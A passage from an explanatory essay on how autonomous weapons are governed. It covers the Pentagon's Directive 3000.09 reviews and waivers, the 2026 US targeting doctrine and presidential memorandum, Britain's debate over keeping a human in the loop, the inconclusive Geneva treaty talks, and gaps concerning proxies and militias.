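| Testing | Realistic trials against an enemy who adapts, with more tests after changes | How many errors are acceptable |
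| Training | The armed services must certify that operators can use the weapon lawfully | How to test their judgement under pressure |
| Legal review | Lawyers must review each purchase or modification | Whether anyone outside the Pentagon sees the result |

A manufacturer cannot meet these obligations through good intentions alone. Honest American reviewers would at least have had questions about a drone like the one that struck Zaporizhzhia, which had no antenna and no apparent way of detecting bystanders.

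### Who approves a weapon, and who can skip the approval

Most weapons that select their own targets need the approval of three senior officials before formal development, and again before the military fields them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff decide both times. The under secretary for research joins them before development, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them before fielding. Among other things, they must verify that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets.

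The most useful provision for wars among civilians requires a new review if a weapon's algorithms, mission, surroundings or targets come to differ substantially from what the officials approved. A unit with a drone approved for hunting tanks on open ground could not load images of pickup trucks and send it into a town without a new review. But the armed service that wants the change has to submit it for review, and the working group that advises on whether a review is necessary does so only when asked.

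Some weapons are exempt, including supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against objects such as incoming missiles. A much wider exemption covers semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. Their software may still find, track, identify and rank possible targets. Under these definitions, a particular formation of tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. The drones at Chasiv Yar, which reportedly attacked whatever people, buildings and vehicles they found, would clearly count as autonomous.

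A drone that searches a town for an insurgent commander's face is harder to classify. The software would identify which passer-by was the commander, and a fatal mistake is most likely at that step. Yet an official could argue that the drone is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review, because an operator selected the man before the launch.

Targeting software may escape the review too, because the directive does not cover systems that are not weapons. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software which combines sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. This would close a large gap. If an officer approves the software's list of names in seconds, the people on it face much the same danger whether the software was bought with the missile or separately.

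The deputy defence secretary can also waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need", and an army at war can nearly always point to such a need. The reviewers themselves may ask for the waiver. The separate duties to test the weapon and have lawyers examine it still apply.

It is unclear whether the review has ever stopped a weapon. In 2019, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense (2023) that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. Either nobody had proposed a weapon that qualified, or officials had waived the requirement. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) and *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) both report that the Pentagon was reluctant to discuss particular weapons.

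Everyone who approves a weapon or waives its review answers to the defence secretary. The reviewers can check one another, but they are not independent, because the secretary can give orders to all of them.

Limited evidence suggests that the Pentagon does not always follow its own guidance. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. The auditors questioned officials from ten AI projects, including systems that identify targets. Four said that their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's tenets for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment. The office that teaches these tenets had filled three of its ten approved posts.

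The survey covered only ten of more than 300 projects. Some were at an early stage, and most of the teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. Alissa Czyz, who directed the survey, pointed out that the tenets come from a memo and are not a formal instruction. The officials who fell short may therefore not have broken any rule, which is a good reason to doubt voluntary guidance.

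### The American changes of 2026

In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine on how the armed forces choose targets. The Pentagon has not released the document, which is unclassified, but Bloomberg's reporters read it and NDTV republished their account. A new chapter on the future describes an expected shift from today's practice, in which a human starts each action, to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". People would move from being in the loop to being on the loop. The chapter adds that the speed of war and the progress of America's adversaries may require "completely autonomous systems".

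The doctrine does not approve any such weapon. It warns against relying too much on AI, holds commanders responsible for obeying the law of war, and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not supply them. A Pentagon spokesperson told Bloomberg that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* also notes that the Pentagon is not publicly known to use any frontier AI model in an autonomous weapon. The spokesperson's statement and the doctrine can both be accurate, since the statement describes current practice and the doctrine describes a possible future. But the spokesperson promised more than Directive 3000.09 requires, and the Pentagon can withdraw a statement more easily than a directive.

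The revised doctrine also has new material on reducing harm to civilians. The doctrine appeared a few weeks after the Pentagon announced an investigation into a strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, which killed an estimated 120 children. The school stood beside a Revolutionary Guards naval base. Bloomberg's account contains no public evidence that AI chose the school or contributed to the error, and it is unclear whether the strike influenced the doctrine. Some targeting experts told Bloomberg that more automation could help prevent mistakes, for example by checking proposed targets against public maps and alerting a person to anything odd.

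On 5 June President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which directs the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. The memorandum calls for reliable, controllable AI that operates within the law, but also for faster adoption and fewer "unnecessary barriers". Anyone rewriting the directive could therefore cite it to support either a stricter or a looser review.

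The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, or substantially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. This is understandable, because a supplier should not be able to switch off a missile defence during an attack. The government's policy is now to reject the kind of control over delivered systems that it once feared Anthropic had.

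The memorandum's section on accountability requires commanders to answer for censorship, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance and breaches of Americans' privacy. The memorandum mentions foreign civilians only in its introduction, as people whom precise AI-enabled operations can spare. The general duty to obey the law covers them, but the memorandum adds no further protection.

Senator Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon how the new directive would prevent autonomous weapons from killing American troops by mistake, and questioned whether 90 days was enough time to analyze the risks. AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reports that Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads US Special Operations Command, could imagine AI deciding what to hit, but said people must first be confident that it would deliver violence only where they intended.

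NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* put the deadline in early September. As of early December, the Pentagon does not appear to have published an update, so as far as the public can tell, the 2023 text still applies.

Plans to field the weapons have moved faster. On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite the military's scattered drone programmes. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that sets dates for nominating a commander, consulting Congress and starting operations by October 2027. According to the memo, Hegseth can delegate his existing powers if Congress does not pass the necessary legislation. The new command does not weaken the directive, and a single headquarters might make the directive's rules easier to enforce. But the command will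 want weapons quickly, and its requests will go to officials who report to the same superior.

Congress could make some of these safeguards harder to remove by writing them into law, because the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive but cannot change a statute without Congress. A Senate committee approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons in 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. LawAI reports that drafts of the 2027 defence bill, which are not binding unless enacted, include provisions on autonomous weapons policy.

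### Britain reconsiders

British policy requires "appropriate human oversight", a phrase that The Cove, an Australian Army website, dates to a November 2024 Ministry of Defence publication. The wording is as vague as the American phrase, because oversight might mean choosing each target or only watching a screen.

British officials had understood their rules to mean that people should always choose the targets. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported in June that the officials were considering dropping this requirement. One official argued that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". Other NATO countries were having similar debates.

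The official made the same argument as Azhnyuk, but from a country that was not under bombardment. An enemy's disregard for human control may be a reason to automate defences against fast attacks, but it does not explain why a British drone should choose its own targets in a town where the enemy has no comparable weapon.

Policy can still constrain an army while it is in force, as Britain's own rules of engagement constrained its use of the Brimstone missile in Afghanistan. Officials who want to relax such a rule presumably think it has some effect.

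### What happened in Geneva

Governments have discussed a treaty for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as booby traps and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

By November 2026 a group of government experts had produced a final report containing "elements for an instrument". Human Rights Watch (2026), together with Amnesty International and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, wanted states to turn these elements within a year into a binding protocol that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations. *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* (Khaama Press, relaying Reuters) reports that about 100 countries favoured binding rules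 fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan.

The conference met from 16 November and ended early on Saturday 21 November with a compromise. The experts have two more years to "elaborate" an instrument and will also recommend whether it should be legally binding. According to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an AP report, campaigners blamed mainly Russia for obstruction during the week but also accused the United States of blocking stronger language.

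Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and insisted that a binding treaty was still possible. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and reminded governments that 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had called for negotiations the month before. Procedural disputes had also kept the conference from reviewing how well states were carrying out the existing convention.

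Nakamitsu has a point, since governments had never agreed to develop an instrument on these weapons in this forum. But the agreement doesn't require anyone to change a weapon. The experts could spend two years on a strong text, and one government could still refuse to make it binding.

### Is the existing law enough?

At the 2021 review conference, the American delegation preferred a non-binding text, which it said would help clarify what international law requires and encourage responsible behaviour. Russia did not want to bind itself in advance, according to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*.

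There is a reasonable case for the American position. The law already forbids attacks on civilians and attacks that cause them excessive harm, whatever weapon an army uses. An officer who sends a drone into a village knowing it cannot tell farmers from fighters breaks this law. Governments can revise a non-binding text quickly as the technology changes. A text that the main military powers accept might also influence more weapons than a treaty they reject. If automated weapons someday harm fewer civilians than soldiers do, a broad ban could also lead to more deaths.

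The Red Cross and the campaigners want a treaty because existing law mostly describes the result an attacker must achieve, not how much control a person must have over the weapon. It forbids disproportionate attacks but does not limit how many hours a drone may search or require anyone to watch it. Each army decides what precautions are enough, and a court can examine that decision only afterwards, if it gets the evidence. The Red Cross proposal would ban autonomous weapons that target people. An inspector could test whether a drone attacks human figures, and would not have to decide what counts as excessive harm.

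The campaigners have the better argument about prevention, but a ban would be difficult to verify because a software change can switch a drone from looking for tanks to looking for people. Verification would require secure records and repeated inspections, which the governments that opposed negotiations would probably dislike even more than the ban itself.

A group of willing states could agree on a treaty outside the consensus process, as happened with anti-personnel mines. Stern reports that campaigners raised this idea in 2021, hoping the group would put pressure on other states. That approach largely worked for mines, but the armies most likely to use autonomous weapons could stay out of a treaty for years, and their allies might hesitate to join one that complicated joint operations.

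### Militias, proxies and covert operations

Directive 3000.09 applies only to Defense Department organisations, which excludes the CIA. It covers Special Operations Command, so a secret military cell like Talon Anvil would have to follow it, though outsiders would struggle to find out whether it did. Trump's memorandum does apply to intelligence agencies, but the only weapons policy it names is the Pentagon's, and it orders a classified annex.

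Proxies such as militias are even harder to regulate. When the United States sells or gives away an autonomous weapon, the directive requires the normal checks on technology security and the disclosure of secrets. It does not require the recipient to test each software change or to train operators as American forces must. Human Rights Watch warned in 2023 that Washington would lose exclusive control over such weapons once they left the country. A government could attach conditions to the transfer, but to enforce them it would need to know how the militia was using the weapon.

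International humanitarian law binds organised armed groups as well as states, and a militia leader who deliberately bombs a market commits a war crime. But a militia has no under secretaries to approve its drones, and probably no lawyers or testers to check them. A treaty forbidding states to supply such groups with autonomous weapons would make the more powerful weapons harder to get, but it would do much less to stop militias from building drones with hobby parts and free software.
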